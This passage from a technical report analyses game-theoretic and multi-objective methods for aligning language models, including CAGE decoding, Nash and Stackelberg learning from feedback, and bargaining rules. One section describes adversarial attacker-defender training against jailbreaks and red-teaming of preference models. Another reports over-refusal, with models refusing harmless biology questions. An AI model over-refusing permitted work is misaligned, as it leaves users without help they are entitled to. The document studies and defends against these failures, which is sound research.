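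This condition cannot hold when any objective bids. An objective keeps a margin of at least τ on every token it bids for, so R is at least τ. The denominator is at most one quarter. Even with two tokens and two objectives, the condition would require τ to be greater than 64τ. With the 50 candidate tokens in Chen and colleagues' experiments, τ would have to be greater than about two million τ (own calculation). The theorem therefore applies only when no objective bids and the model keeps its base probabilities.

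With two objectives, the contraction argument gives the same kind of stability for any positive τ. With three objectives, a small change can have a large effect. In the game with tokens W, X, Y and Z, if the base probability of W falls from 91% to 90.8% and X, Y and Z share the difference, the equilibrium with low bids disappears. An algorithm that starts with no bids then gives W a probability of 62% instead of 80% (own calculation).

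### The experiments

The method can work despite the errors in its theorems, and Chen and colleagues report large improvements. Their main experiment uses Alpaca-7B as the base model and 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset about the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the weights on the two objectives, set τ to 0.1, considered 50 candidate tokens at each step, and scored the outputs with reward models.

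The experiments compared CAGE with three other methods. MOD fine-tunes a separate model for each objective and blends their outputs. GenARM trains a reward model for each objective and adds these models' token scores to the base model's. PARM does something similar with a single reward model that takes the user's weights as an input. CAGE used the reward models trained for GenARM.

One of the two measures, hypervolume, is the size of the region of helpfulness and harmlessness scores above a fixed reference point that a method's results match or beat. The other, the mean inner product, is the average score after weighting each objective as the user asked.

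| | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Hypervolume, Alpaca-65B | Mean inner product, Alpaca-7B | Mean inner product, Alpaca-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 261.26 | 356.32 | 0.795 | 0.828 |
| MOD | 114.05 | – | 0.513 | – |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 262.23 | 0.506 | 0.722 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 221.96 | 0.502 | 0.657 |

On the 7B model, CAGE's hypervolume is 129% higher than MOD's, the best of the other methods, and its mean inner product is 55% higher (own calculation). Chen and colleagues report these gains as more than 200% and more than 150%, apparently because they gave CAGE's scores as percentages of MOD's instead of the increases. When the same 7B reward models steer the 65B model, the gains over GenARM are 36% and 15%.

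Even the corrected gains are large, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the game. CAGE at τ = 0.1 steers the model much harder than GenARM does. When two tokens differ by 1 in their total offers, CAGE multiplies the odds between them by about 22,000. GenARM adds the weighted scores directly, so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by only 2.7 (own calculation). Chen and colleagues' own tests suggest that this strength matters. In a separate set of runs, CAGE's hypervolume was between 313 and 329 at τ = 0.1 with 10, 20 or 100 candidate tokens. With 50 tokens, it was 271 at τ = 0.2 and 219 at τ = 0.4. (These figures are not comparable with the main results, because the runs used different weights.)

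Isolating the effect of bidding would require a comparison with a weighted sum of the same reward scores at the same τ, and none of the three other methods is one. There is some reason to expect such a sum to do well, because the mean inner product is itself a weighted sum, and for a given τ no other policy achieves a higher weighted score minus the KL penalty. The model also always took the most probable token instead of sampling, so the game and the weighted sum would produce the same text in the two-token case, where both favour the first token. In the poisonous gas example, they would differ at τ = 0.25, where the game favours the full answer and the weighted sum favours the partial one, but not at τ = 0.1.

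Each reward score is the logarithm of the reward model's probability for a token minus the logarithm of the base model's, so it is negative whenever the reward model gives the token a lower probability than the base model does. An offer must lie between zero and the score, which is impossible when the score is negative, so the scores need some adjustment before the game makes sense. Adding the same amount to all of an objective's scores would leave its offers unchanged. Setting the negative scores to zero could change them, because a slightly bad token and a terrible one would then have the same score (own calculation).

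The gains were much smaller with three objectives. Chen and colleagues added humour to helpfulness and harmlessness, used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the base model, and compared CAGE only with GenARM, on 200 prompts and 31 sets of weights. Hypervolume rose from 7.17 to 7.26, or 1.3%, and the mean inner product from 0.684 to 0.723, or 5.7%. CAGE did best when the user cared only about helpfulness and humour, raising hypervolume from 1.60 to 2.26, but it did worse than GenARM when the user cared only about harmlessness and humour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the base model may already be harmless enough to leave little for the bidding to improve. This is also the experiment in which the equilibrium is not guaranteed to be unique, so some results could depend on the algorithm's starting offers.

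CAGE took 67 seconds per prompt in the main experiment, compared with 22 for GenARM and 14 for PARM, because it solves a game at every token. Much of that time may be avoidable. With two objectives and 50 candidate tokens, the algorithm searches for 100 separate offers. But each objective's offers follow from its margin, so a solver needs to find only the two margins (own calculation).

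## Answers that beat one another in a circle: equilibrium as the target of training

CAGE runs the game between objectives while the model writes. Developers can also put a game into training, so that the finished model plays an equilibrium strategy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind. People compare answers in pairs, and a preference model learns to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to another, so the method needs no scores for individual answers.

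### Three answers, none of them best

Suppose three equally large groups of people compare answers to the question about cleaning products.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
| 2 | Partial answer | Refusal | Full answer |
| 3 | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer |

The third group thinks a model should either refuse or answer in full. Everyone's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer the full answer to the partial one, two thirds prefer the partial answer to a refusal, and two thirds prefer a refusal to the full answer. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) analyse a cycle with this structure in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*.

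No set of scores can fit these preferences, because each answer would need a higher score than the next one around the circle. A reward model will still produce scores, but they depend on which comparisons its data includes. The usual Bradley-Terry model calculates the probability that people prefer one answer to another from the difference between their scores. If the data left out the comparison between the full answer and the refusal, the model would predict that 80% of people prefer the full answer, when only 33% do (own calculation). Leaving out a different comparison would give a different answer the highest score.

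Pásztor and colleagues looked for cycles among 20 responses to each prompt in a validation set, comparing the responses by majority vote of five reward models for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They found at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. The reward models agreed with human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time, so some of these cycles may come from the models' errors.

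Nash learning instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Two policies each answer the prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer, so the two payoffs add up to 1. In the example, a policy that always gives the same answer loses two thirds of the time to the answer that beats it. The only equilibrium is the policy that gives each answer a third of the time, which never wins less than half the time. Any single answer ties with itself, beats one of the other two and loses to the other, so its win rate against this mixture is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2.

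This guarantee holds only on average over people and samples. A mixture is poorly suited to a question about poisonous gas, because anyone who asks three times has a 70% chance of getting the full answer at least once (own calculation).

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture of answers reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a single answer does, and that it is less sensitive to the make-up of the population, since it changes smoothly when the groups are nearly equal in size. However, the mixture can jump when their sizes differ more. With groups of 49%, 30% and 21%, the equilibrium policy gives a full answer 58% of the time, gives a partial answer 2% of the time and refuses 40% of the time. With groups of 51%, 29% and 20%, the full answer beats both others, so the equilibrium policy never refuses (own calculation).

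### Equilibria that players can exchange

Now suppose the model can word the full answer in two ways that everybody considers equally good. The full answer still gets a third of the probability, but any division of that third between the two wordings is an equilibrium. This gives a continuum of equilibria, as in the two-node electricity market with a full line.

Here the multiplicity does much less harm. Every equilibrium gives each player a payoff of one half, and the players need not agree on which one they are playing. Let u(p, q) be the first player's payoff when it plays p and the second plays q, and suppose that (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. Then

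u(p, q) ≥ u(p′, q) ≥ u(p′, q′) ≥ u(p, q′) ≥ u(p, q)

The first and third steps hold because the first player cannot gain by changing its strategy at an equilibrium. The second and fourth hold because the second player, who gains when u falls, cannot gain either. The chain ends where it began, so all four payoffs are equal. Therefore p′ is a best response to q, and q to p′, so the two also form an equilibrium.

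The proof works in any game whose payoffs add up to a constant, including zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The second and fourth steps fail in the other games with several equilibria. In the checking game, agents that play strategies from different equilibria earn less in total than they would in either equilibrium. In the two-node market, if a generator bids 4, as in one equilibrium, and a consumer bids 7, as in another, they trade only 0.75 units instead of 1 (own calculation).

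Exchangeable equilibria can still produce different behaviour. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) write in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that preference games typically have infinitely many equilibria. Having infinitely many requires exact ties. If instead 51% of people prefer the second wording of the full answer to the first, and the two do equally well against everything else, the equilibrium is unique and never uses the first wording (own calculation), so a tiny preference decides the wording of a third of the model's outputs.

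### What a KL penalty settles and what it costs

Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from each policy's payoff and add the rival's penalty, which makes the first policy's payoff

P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖π₀) + τ · KL(π′‖π₀)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′. This game has exactly one equilibrium. A policy's win rate is linear in its own probabilities, and the penalty makes its payoff strictly concave, so it has only one best response to any rival. The payoffs still add up to 1, so equilibria remain exchangeable. If there were two equilibria, the first player's strategies in both would be best responses to the same rival, and would therefore have to be identical. Each objective in CAGE also has a single best response, but the payoffs there do not add up to a constant, and three objectives can have three equilibria.

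Munos and colleagues' own proof uses Rosen's condition. When they compare two pairs of policies, (π₁, π₁′) and (π₂, π₂′), the win rates cancel out of Rosen's product, leaving

−τ · [KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) + KL(π₁′‖π₂′) + KL(π₂′‖π₁′)]

which is negative unless the two pairs are the same. The result assumes a tabular policy, meaning one with a separately adjustable probability for every possible answer. It also applies only to answers that the base model might give. Cai and colleagues state this as a restriction to policies with the same support as the base model, which means that they give positive probability to the same answers.

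The equilibrium policy follows the same formula as the policy for a single combined score, except that each answer's win rate against the policy itself replaces the score. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of players who choose better options more often but not always.

The penalty makes the outcome depend on the base model. The table shows the equilibrium for the three equal-sized groups when the base model gives 60% full answers, 20% partial answers and 20% refusals. The last column gives the highest win rate any rival policy could achieve. In every row but the last, that rival is a policy that always refuses (own calculation).

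| Policy | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 56.7% |
| τ = 1 | 60% | 19% | 21% | 56.8% |
| τ = 0.1 | 47% | 17% | 35% | 55.0% |
| τ = 0.01 | 34% | 31% | 35% | 50.4% |
| No penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |

At τ = 1, training makes the policy very slightly easier to beat than the base model. With the same annotators and preferences, if the base model refused 60% of the time and gave each of the other two answers 20% of the time, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 would have 47% refusals and 17% full answers (own calculation).

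Cai and colleagues therefore guarantee a win rate of at least one half only for the game without a penalty. With the penalty, a rival's win rate can exceed one half, but by at most τ times the rival's KL divergence from the base model minus the equilibrium policy's (own calculation). The equilibrium policy is thus safe against rivals that stay close to the base model, but a rival far from the base model may beat it.

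The starting point still influences the result when the penalty is removed. Chen, Zhou and colleagues study an algorithm without a penalty, Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU), in games where some equilibrium uses every answer. They prove it converges to the equilibrium closest to the starting policy in KL divergence. Unlike in the energy models, a developer can work out the result in advance, and all the possible results have the same win rate.

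### When one policy answers first

Pásztor and colleagues replace simultaneous answers with a leader and a follower. The leader answers the prompt. The follower sees that answer and tries to give one that people prefer.

In this game, the equilibrium is unique if both policies have a positive KL penalty and their base policies give every answer some probability. The follower has a separate problem for each answer it might see, and that problem does not depend on how often the leader gives the answer. By the formula for a single score, each of these problems has one solution. The leader can then treat the follower's responses as fixed, so its own problem also has a single score and one solution.

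When one policy leads and the other follows, and there are no penalties, there is an equilibrium in which neither policy randomises, but there may be others. If the three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of people, the simultaneous game has an equilibrium with 50% full answers, 20% partial answers and 30% refusals. With a leader, the equilibrium is that the leader gives the full answer and the follower refuses. The leader then loses 60% of the time, but its other two answers would lose 65% and 75% of the time (own calculation). If the groups are equal in size, all three answers are equally good for the leader, so it can mix them in any proportions in equilibrium.

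Moving first was an advantage in the light-or-heavy game, but it is a disadvantage in a preference cycle, because every answer has another that beats it. The follower can be useful to someone who wants to see alternatives. With equal groups, a person who draws three independent answers from the equal mixture has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite. If each new answer is instead chosen to beat the last, three answers cover the whole cycle.

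Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters as both leader and follower and compared it with one trained by Nash learning. As judged by a preference model, the leader's answers beat the Nash model's 50.3% of the time, and the follower's beat them 59.4% of the time. With a larger model, the follower also beat the leader on AlpacaEval 2.0, which approximates human comparisons, by 44.6% to 35.0%. But the follower was worse at doing exactly what the user asked, scoring 61.9% on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, against the leader's 71.7%.

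Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the same order of moves to look for mistakes in preference models. The payoff is the disagreement among five such models about which of two answers is better. The follower tries to increase this disagreement, and the leader tries to give answers that limit how far it can rise. Their uniqueness theorem also requires finite sets of prompts and answers, positive penalties and full support. The theorem corrects a slip in Pásztor and colleagues' formula for the leader, which omits the follower's penalty even though Pásztor and colleagues include it in the objective. The slip does not affect uniqueness (own calculation).

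Training nearly tripled the average disagreement. Formenti and colleagues then counted the comparisons where disagreement was high and another language model judged the five models' average verdict to be wrong. The share of such comparisons rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, although errors of all kinds fell from 34.3% to 19.4% of comparisons. The game therefore helps find errors that show up as disagreement, but would miss those on which all five models agree.

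### An attacker and a defender with different aims

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train two separate models against each other. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it without changing its meaning. The defender sees only the rewritten text. It earns a reward for helping with harmless requests and for deflecting harmful ones by offering safe, related information. The attacker earns a reward when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

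These payoffs do not add up to a constant. In a zero-sum version, the attacker would succeed whenever the defender produced gibberish, because gibberish is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Paulus and colleagues wanted attacks that make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, so they gave the attacker its own objective.

They state that this game has a unique equilibrium for tabular policies with a KL penalty. They argue that the defender's problem does not depend on the attacker and has one solution for each text, so the attacker's problem then has one solution too. This reasoning works for a leader and a follower, but their solution for the defender depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, information the real defender does not have. The defender should deflect a text that the attacker uses mostly for harmful requests and help with one used mostly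 for harmless requests, so its best response does depend on the attacker. The concavity argument shows only that each player has one best response to the other, which does not guarantee a single equilibrium when the payoffs do not add up to a constant (own calculation).

The experimental results do not depend on the claim. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of the prepared attacks in HarmBench fell from 31.6% to 4.7%, and that of PAIR, a method that adapts its attacks to the model, fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The model still helped with 94.4% of harmless requests in the WildJailbreak test, compared with 100% before. Llama-3.1-8B also became much safer, but the share of these harmless requests it helped with fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, a substantial loss of helpfulness.

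Much of the safety gain does not require the attacker to keep improving. When the attacker learned only the correct output format, attacks on the Qwen model succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench and 16.6% on WildJailbreak, compared with 4.7% and 8.5% in the full game. The version of the models that generated the training examples mattered more. Paulus and colleagues normally used a running average of each network's recent parameters. When they used the latest parameters instead, attack success rates rose to 19.9% and 49.5%.

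### From a table of answers to a neural network

Averaging matters because training against the latest policy can cycle. In the three-answer game, if the policy leans towards full answers, refusals win more often and training makes them more common. Partial answers then start to win more often, followed by full answers again. Suppose each update multiplies an answer's probability by the exponential of a fixed step size times its win rate. Without a penalty, every update then moves the policy further from the equal mixture, unless it started there (own calculation).

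The policies fail to settle even though the game has an equilibrium, just as the bids in CAGE sometimes fail to settle. In zero-sum games, the average of all the policies produced during training often converges even when the policies themselves do not. But to deploy that average, a developer would have to store many versions of a large model, so researchers look for last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

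Efforts to train toward an equilibrium have largely succeeded for tabular policies. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and the base model. After T updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates at τ = 0.1, but 80 million at τ = 0.001 (own calculation), the setting that worked best for Pásztor and colleagues. A small penalty therefore keeps the equilibrium close to people's preferences, but many more updates are needed before the bound guarantees that the policy is near that equilibrium.

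Later algorithms have faster guarantees. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) achieves linear convergence in the penalised game, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. If some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability, OMWU also converges linearly, without a penalty, after an initial phase in which it may oscillate. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a simpler update with a carefully chosen step size. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) covers players who must learn the payoffs from samples, and reaches nearly the best possible rate. Formenti and colleagues prove linear convergence for their leader and follower if the follower learns faster. Cycling is not a danger there, because the follower's best response to a given answer never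 changes.

None of these proofs covers a large language model. A network cannot change the probability of one answer without affecting others, and a payoff concave in the probabilities need not be concave in the network's parameters, as Pásztor and colleagues point out. Gradient steps may therefore stop at a local equilibrium or keep moving. The practical algorithms also differ from those in the theorems. Munos and colleagues' neural version takes one gradient step where Nash-MD solves an optimisation problem, and it blends the policies token by token instead of over complete answers.

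Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared algorithms on artificial preference games. With tabular policies and 10 answers, OMWU converged linearly, while methods with a penalty stalled at a distance from the equilibrium set by the penalty. OMWU also did best with a small neural network and 100 answers. Three algorithms that solve an inner optimisation problem at each step failed to converge even after extensive tuning, possibly because each inner problem got only ten steps. The team lacked the resources to test a language model. Formenti and colleagues trained language models and found that training often became unstable until they gradually raised the follower's learning rate relative to the leader's.

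There is some evidence that Nash learning works in practice despite these gaps. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of its current self and the base model, with a weight of one eighth on the base model. It beat all 13 other models in the comparison, winning 59.8% of the time against one trained on a conventional reward. Munos and colleagues caution that this does not show that Nash learning is better, because the two methods used different learned models of people's preferences and the team did not tune each method separately. Beating 13 models also does not show that no other policy would beat this one.

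This tournament's results contain a small cycle. The conventional model beat the one trained purely against itself, which beat a model built from averaged parameters, which beat the conventional model. All three margins were about 51% to 49%, so they could be noise.

Deployment can undo the guarantee even if training reaches the equilibrium exactly, because developers often make a model choose its most probable output instead of sampling. The policy for τ = 0.1 in the table would then always give the full answer, and a policy that always refuses would beat it two thirds of the time (own calculation).

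## Models trained on conflicting objectives: how far behaviour is settled in practice

Nash learning and CAGE both aim at an equilibrium. Most developers use the simpler method of combining the objectives into one reward, either by adding weighted scores or by training a single reward model on examples of each objective. In theory, fixed weights and a KL penalty leave only one best policy. Trained models are less predictable than this theory suggests, and the existence of several equilibria is only one possible reason.

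### Reward models that learn two objectives at once

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* compares reward models trained on the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF dataset, the harmlessness part, or both (the mixed kind). In this dataset, people chose the better of two responses. Each of the three kinds was trained from six small language models, with three random seeds per model (numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the order of the data), which makes 54 reward models. The tests check whether a reward model gives the right response the highest score. The averages in the table were calculated for this report.

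| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 96% | under 1% | 42% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Answer safe requests that sound dangerous | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| Average of 8 harmlessness tests | 71% | 31% | 61% |
| Average of 17 helpfulness tests | 44% | 51% | 50% |

The mixed models lose almost nothing on helpfulness and about ten points on harmlessness. The averages don't show that the harmlessness loss is very uneven. The models handle offensive requests well, but for dangerous requests they score the harmful response above the refusal more than half the time.

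The damage looks larger on the paper's own measure, retention, which is the share of items that at least one specialised model got right that the mixed model also got right. Retention is 57% for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. But the two specialised models tend to make opposite mistakes, so at least one of them gets most items right, and random guessing on two-choice items would give 50% retention (own calculation).

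The interference seems to come partly from neurons that both objectives share. About half of the important neurons are shared, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered harmlessness by 10 points and helpfulness by 4.4, while switching off those specific to one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2. When the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialised model into the mixed one, the two copies usually pushed the harmlessness results in opposite directions. This pattern hardly appeared on the helpfulness tests.

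Two explanations fit these results. The models may be too small to represent both standards, in which case larger ones should do better on both sets of tests. Or the balance of examples may weight training towards helpfulness, in which case adding harmlessness examples should lead to fewer harmlessness errors and more helpfulness errors. Multiple equilibria don't explain the results, because the mixed model minimises a single loss.

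### One objective falls while the others rise

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) looks at the next stage, where reinforcement learning trains the language model itself. In the main experiment, the model solves maths problems and earns rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Lu and Jiang tried nine established ways of combining the rewards. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn. With the other eight, accuracy rose and then fell while answers became shorter and clearer. With a plain weighted sum, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36.

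The damage was easier to see in the programs and summaries. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They scored higher for faithfulness, but their coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

Lu and Jiang's explanation starts from what one small update does. It makes outputs with a high combined score s more likely, so an objective's average reward r changes by approximately

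η · Cov(r, s)

where η is the step size and the covariance is taken over the model's current outputs. An objective improves if the outputs that score well on it also tend to score well overall. Because the covariance depends on what the model currently produces, its sign can change during training.

In the cleaning-products example from the first section, helpfulness peaks and then declines during training, even though there is only one score and one optimum. Suppose training starts from the base model and repeatedly takes small steps that increase the equal-weight sum. Average helpfulness first rises from 3.15 to 3.27 as the muddled answers disappear, then falls to 3.01 because partial answers, which are less helpful, replace full ones. Harmlessness rises throughout, from 1.80 to 2.97 (own calculation).

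However, the covariance does not explain the main experiment, where accuracy on maths fell even though it had a negative covariance with the combined score on almost none of the prompts. It is a better explanation for an instruction-following task, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly below its starting value. For the interference that covariance does not explain, Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall near poor solutions that favour the easy objectives, especially if the model rarely produces the best output at the start. This would help explain why the results depend so much on the base model. Of 30 runs on maths, 19 showed interference, and 18 of those used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most methods improved all three objectives.

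The model was also trained on accuracy alone, to check whether reinforcement learning is simply unstable. Accuracy ended at 0.535, which was 0.059 below its peak, compared with a fall of 0.141 when all three objectives counted. So roughly two fifths of the larger fall could be due to instability, and the rest comes from combining the objectives (own calculation). Multiple equilibria are not needed to explain either part, since the fall occurs with fixed weights.

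The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target, and never lowers a weight. With the highest target tested, final accuracy on maths rose from 0.358 to 0.435 and the fall from the peak shrank from 0.149 to 0.101, while conciseness dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy carried 74% of the total weight, so part of the gain may come from the larger weight rather than the timing of the changes. A low target did not help, and COVER did not stop the summaries from collapsing.

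### Choosing the compromise by a rule

COVER adjusts weights but has no view on which compromise is the right one. Bargaining theory does. It starts from a disagreement point, the payoff dᵢ that each party gets if they fail to agree. Nash's bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the gains over that point:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where every gain must be at least zero. If any party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule protects each objective in a way that a sum does not. (Nash's name is on both ideas, but a bargaining solution is a joint choice and a Nash equilibrium is not.)

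*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this rule with two others. The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Each rule follows from a different set of axioms, so a developer who chooses a rule is also choosing its axioms.

The cleaning-products example shows how much the choice matters. This report's own calculation uses the base model's averages as the disagreement point, so each objective must do at least as well as before training, and omits the KL penalty.

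| Rule | Full answer | Partial answer | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (also 15% refusals, 5% muddles) | 60% | 20% | 3.15 | 1.80 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Nash bargaining | 37.5% | 62.5% | 3.38 | 2.25 |
| Egalitarian | 45% | 55% | 3.45 | 2.10 |

The weighted sum makes the model less helpful than it was, which both bargaining rules forbid. The two rules differ in how often they would have the model give the dangerous details.

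The rules also respond differently to a change of units, which matters because the scale of a reward model's scores is largely arbitrary. Doubling all the harmlessness scores doesn't change the Nash solution, because doubling one factor doubles every product. Under the egalitarian rule, full answers rise to 51%. The weighted sum then gives partial answers and refusals the same score (own calculation). For language models, this invariance is probably the best argument for the Nash rule.

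The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule agrees with Nash's in this example, but only because the available trade-offs lie along a straight line. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a case where the two rules differ. Two parties divide a pie, and one is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives the other party 66.7% of the pie, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8%. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes this as a general tendency of the Nash solution to respond more strongly to one side's bargaining advantage.

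**A Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point.** All these rules need a disagreement point, and two training objectives have no obvious one. Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, obtain one from a game. Their optimiser first divides the network's parameters into blocks and adjusts each block to reduce that block's own loss, until the slopes are nearly zero. The losses at that point become the disagreement point, and a second phase trains the whole network to maximise the Nash product of the improvements over these losses.

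A bargaining rule gives one outcome for each disagreement point, but a game with several equilibria has several possible disagreement points, so the outcome still depends on which equilibrium occurs. The light-or-heavy game between helpfulness and harmlessness had three equilibria. If the disagreement point is the equilibrium with a full answer, no alternative is better for both objectives, so bargaining changes nothing and the model answers in full. If it is the equilibrium with a refusal, the model refuses. Only the mixed equilibrium, where both objectives get a payoff of 2, leads to the partial answer (own calculation).

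Foglia and colleagues check only the first-order conditions, so the first phase may stop at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium. The second phase also replaces each gain with a smoothed version, so that its logarithm is defined even when the gain is negative. With their settings, the smoothing removes most of the bargaining effect when gains are small. For gains of 0.01 and 0.02, the true Nash product gives the first objective twice the weight of the second, while the smoothed version gives it only about 1% more weight than the second (own calculation). The optimiser outperformed three kinds of competing method on a small physics problem, and the second phase improved an image generator. Neither test involved a language model, and it is also unclear which of a language model's parameters should belong to which objective.

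**Pareto-lenient consensus.** Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that ordinary methods stop too early, at points where the objectives' gradients cancel out. Their method lets one objective get worse for a while if the others gain enough. When a token is bad for one objective and the others have a combined surplus S, the method multiplies the penalty from the losing objective by

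2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

where τ is a temperature here, not the strength of a KL penalty. A large surplus removes nearly the whole penalty.

Tan and colleagues call the points they want to escape "risk-averse equilibria", but their definition also covers good compromises. Suppose a single number x controls behaviour, and each objective's score falls with the squared distance from its best value, which is x = 1 for one objective and x = −1 for the other. The sum of the scores is highest at x = 0, and no other value is better for both objectives. Yet x = 0 meets the definition, because each score would still rise if x moved towards that objective's best value. The "consensus equilibrium" that the method is meant to reach requires both slopes to be close to zero, which happens nowhere in this example (own calculation). The proof of convergence assumes that such conflicts fade as training proceeds.

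The formula also ignores how large the loss is, which seems a poor property for a safety objective. For example, with two equally weighted objectives and τ = 0.05, a token might gain 0.5 for helpfulness and lose 5 for harmlessness. A weighted sum gives −2.25 and strongly discourages the token, while the lenient method gives +0.25 and encourages it (own calculation).

The reported results are good all the same. Another language model rated the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model at 7.49 on average for helpfulness and harmlessness. It gave 7.03 to GAPO, which looks for updates that improve every objective, and 6.49 to RiC, which writes the desired rewards into the prompt. But a model trained on only one of the two objectives scored 7.13, and the published error figures cover differences between test questions, not between training runs. When Tan and colleagues varied the temperature from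 0.01 to 5, the combined scores for humour and helpfulness were 2.68, 2.72, 1.66, 2.38 and 1.77. Either temperature or luck in individual runs could produce that pattern.

### Requests where the written principles conflict

Developers also write down principles for their models in documents called model specifications or constitutions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how models behave when these principles conflict. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. One request asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

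Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. All five models failed on 1.1% of random requests from the collection, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with each other. Zhang and colleagues trace some of these failures to contradictions in the specification. For example, if a request could serve either research or harm, answering it may break a safety rule, and refusing it may break the instruction to assume good intentions.

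Even so, at least one of the five answers passed in about 95% of the high-disagreement cases, so requests for which no answer can pass seem uncommon. Vagueness looks like the larger problem. In one case all five models refused to explain how to build a weapon for self-defence, but some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing, and the judges passed every answer. Pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect.

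The models could be at different equilibria of the same game, but the experiment provides no evidence that they are. The companies use different data, principles and training methods, and their models differ systematically. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini models favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Some disagreement arose because Anthropic had put a separate safety filter on Claude 4 Opus, which was the main reason it refused many harmless biology questions that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. Each model also gave only one answer per request, so some of the disagreement may come from random sampling.

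### Training runs that differ only in their seed

Comparing runs of the same training recipe removes most of these differences. The clearest study involves no conflicting objectives. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, and changed only the seed. The final losses were all within 5%. They then fine-tuned each model to work out angles between cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

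On new questions of the same type, the median model was right 89% of the time. On questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park also traced the cause to how the models represented the cities internally. When they trained two poor models to imitate a good model's internal representation of the cities, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%. The models had found solutions that were almost equally good for the training task but differed internally, and the difference appeared only in later training. This result can be explained by many equally good optima but not by multiple equilibria, because each stage of ordinary training had a single objective.

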